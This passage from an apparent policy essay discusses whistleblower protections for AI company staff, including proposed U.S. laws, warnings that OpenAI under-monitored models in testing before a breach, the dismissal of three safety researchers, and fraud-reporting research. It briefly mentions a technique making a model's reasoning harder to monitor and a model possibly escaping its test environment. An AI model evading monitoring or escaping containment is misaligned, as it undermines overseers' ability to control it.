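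The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply a similar standard nationwide. An employee who reasonably believed that a danger or violation was real would be protected even if she was wrong. She would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department took more than 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

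A short deadline could defeat many claims. The bill gives employees years to file a lawsuit, but the initial complaint would follow a procedure from aviation law that normally allows only 90 days. Someone who spent four months negotiating with a former employer before filing a complaint might lose the right to sue.

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical terms in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the terms a better chance of a vote. Congress had passed neither version by late August.

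### Two warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The article says the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Its opening, reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), adds that the newspaper saw the messages and that the workers said no extra security measures followed.

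OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article. He also said OpenAI needed to improve faster. Constantin reports that House Democrats later complained about an earlier OpenAI reply, dated 31 August, which had not mentioned the two warnings.

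The emails show that executives knew of the concern and put the schedule first, but not that better monitoring would have prevented the breach. More monitoring would have helped only if somebody had acted on what it found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own technical report described several missed signals, including an alert from a cybersecurity monitoring tool on 27 June.

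A ban on retaliation would not have solved the two employees' main problem, which was that executives heard them and carried on. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. That might have put the warnings before the board, but only if the employees had used the process and believed the danger met the Act's threshold. The Act does not require anyone to delay a test while the company considers a report.

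### The firing of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the breach, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation.

OpenAI said that the dismissed safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the breach. In a later statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation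 had found violations of "clear policies".

The researchers gave more detail in social media posts and in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
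| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was coordinating an effort by several companies to keep models possible to monitor, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, had asked the IT department to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

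They also denied leaking information to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their work on limiting such techniques. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they believe OpenAI used the stated reasons as pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this.

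Constantin adds an allegation missing from OpenAI's public statements. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the breach. That setting can hide improper sharing, but people who handle sensitive material also use it to limit what a thief could read. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to want staff to keep messages about work, since it was facing official inquiries.

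The researchers and OpenAI disagree mainly about which rules applied. The researchers wrote that they acted within "the working norms of the time", which falls short of saying they complied with every written policy. OpenAI said its policies were clear, while the researchers said it was making some of them up during the investigation. The policies, and the messages in which managers approved or refused particular disclosures, could settle much of this, but OpenAI has not published them.

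Earlier dismissals are just as hard to judge from outside. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat her case as part of a pattern. They may be right, but a company that dismissed people for good reasons might also decline to publish the evidence.

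Staff may stop talking to outside evaluators if they think a colleague lost her job for something her managers had allowed, even if the company wants those conversations to continue. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside evaluators. A clear statement would help whatever happened in their cases.

In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

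### Information shared with private safety groups

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but they probably wouldn't legally qualify as whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, as saying that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company. Bullock knows of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

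There is a good case for his view. A regulator has legal duties and answers to elected officials, while anybody can set up a group and call it a safety organisation. Such a group might have poor security or be funded by a competitor. If the law protected every disclosure to these groups, an employee could hand over valuable secrets and the company would have little recourse.

The argument against it is that private evaluators do much of the work that regulators do in other industries, and may be the only people outside the company who can tell whether a complaint about a model is right. Lawmakers could address Bullock's objection by protecting disclosures only to government-approved evaluators that meet security standards and keep trade secrets confidential.

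Even that might not have helped Korbak, who says he was doing the job his employer gave him and does not claim to have gone behind its back to expose wrongdoing. For that kind of work, a clear contract between the company and the evaluator would be more useful. The contract could list the subjects staff may discuss and name a manager who can quickly approve anything else. The company could promise not to discipline anyone who stayed within those limits, and an independent person could decide disputes about what the limits meant.

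### The companies' own reporting policies

The leading companies have made several promises to staff who raise concerns. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over non-disparagement agreements. The policy provides a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report concerns to government agencies.

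The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it. Complaints about that officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, a commitment that would have covered Kokotajlo's situation. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible breaches of its policies or the law, but this general code was not written for the risks of advanced AI.

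Anthropic's channel is for reporting breaches of the company's own policy, which is a weakness because the company can change that policy. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, staff could no longer report a decision to continue in those circumstances as a breach. OpenAI's policy is broader, but the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring evidently did not get the response they wanted.

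All these policies leave the final decision with the company. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch et al. (2026) argue that OpenAI has policed its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. They note that when the firings took place, OpenAI's president had just signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. The authors help whistleblowers or have worked at an AI company, and they take the researchers' side on disputed facts. But their main point does not depend on those facts. A company that investigates a complaint about its own executives, and then decides what happens to the person who complained, has an obvious conflict of interest.

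### Evidence from other industries

Employees often know about misconduct that auditors and regulators miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees whose names were known to the researchers, 82% lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The true share may be lower, since someone who reported without trouble is less likely to become publicly known.

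Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can claim part of what the government recovers, employees uncovered 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Some of this gap may have other causes. For example, more employees may be able to see a hospital's false bills than a company's false balance sheet.

Rewards would be harder to arrange for AI. They usually come out of fines or recovered money, and there may be neither if a dangerous act is legal. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A 30% share of that, the most that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, would be $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. In survey experiments for *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel found that offering money could also be counterproductive when people already felt a strong moral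 duty to report, as many AI safety researchers probably do.

Internal reporting may help prevent problems as well as reveal them. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed more than a million reports from a company that runs hotlines for American businesses. Firms that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In an article about the research, they wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

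The study does not prove that the reports caused the improvement, since well-managed firms may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. But it is a good reason not to treat many reports as a sign of a bad company.

Legal protection against retaliation has a weaker record. Moberly (*Unfulfilled Expectations*, 2007) studied the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal. Employees won only 3.6% of the cases that Department of Labor investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went to the department's judges. Moberly attributed this partly to officials interpreting the law too narrowly.

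The proposed federal AI law would use the same department and similar rules, so these figures matter for its remedies. Double back pay covers an employee's lost pay on average only if she has at least a 50% chance of winning. If her chance were 3.6%, it would be worth about seven cents for each dollar lost. That estimate is too pessimistic, because some cases settle, weak claims lower the average, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers do not have to prove that their employer meant to retaliate. But it suggests that a generous remedy will reassure few employees if they rarely win.

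Workers may also be more willing to report concerns if losing their job would hurt them less financially. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety when American states increased unemployment benefits. This finding is more relevant to AI than the fraud studies because the complaints concerned dangers to people. However, unemployment benefits would mean little to a well-paid researcher.

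Top AI researchers also have protection because companies value them highly. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), drawing on Axios, describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Companies have offered some of these researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so executives have reason to listen to them. Contractors who test models for an hourly wage have much less influence, and SB 53 does not cover them.

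Fraud and AI danger differ most in what an investigator can check, since a false invoice exists even if nobody is harmed. An employee who warns that a model might escape its test environment may be right to worry even if the model never escapes, and an escape wouldn't prove that the employee was right about the cause. The findings about fear and retaliation therefore probably apply to AI better than the findings about detection. A regulator who receives such a warning would need access to the company's tests and staff who can interpret them.

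### Secrecy and security

AI companies have secrets to protect. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI. Open discussion helps staff find problems, but it also increases the amount of information a hacker could steal. Every outside organisation that receives the same information is another possible target.

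Secrecy rules can also hide poor security. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI accused of leaking, has said he had earlier warned the board that the company's defences against foreign spies were inadequate. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. The federal bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

Most safety warnings don't need to reveal much. An employee can tell a regulator that her company ran a dangerous test unmonitored, and give the date, without explaining how the model works. The regulator could use that report to demand the technical details from the company, under the regulator's confidentiality rules.

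The dispute over Astra shows a harder case. If a new design makes a model's reasoning difficult to monitor, an employee can't explain the danger without revealing part of the design, which is a trade secret. The employee needs someone outside the company who can understand the design and keep it confidential. A government office with technical staff and secure systems would suit this better than a journalist or a small non-profit. The company would also benefit, because employees who trust an official channel have less reason to leak.

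The EU's directive offers a reasonable rule for going public. Staff may report to the authorities straight away, but the directive protects them for telling the public only if the authorities fail to act in time, the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or going to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. Under such a rule, OpenAI's two employees could have taken their emails to a regulator as soon as the executives put the release date first.
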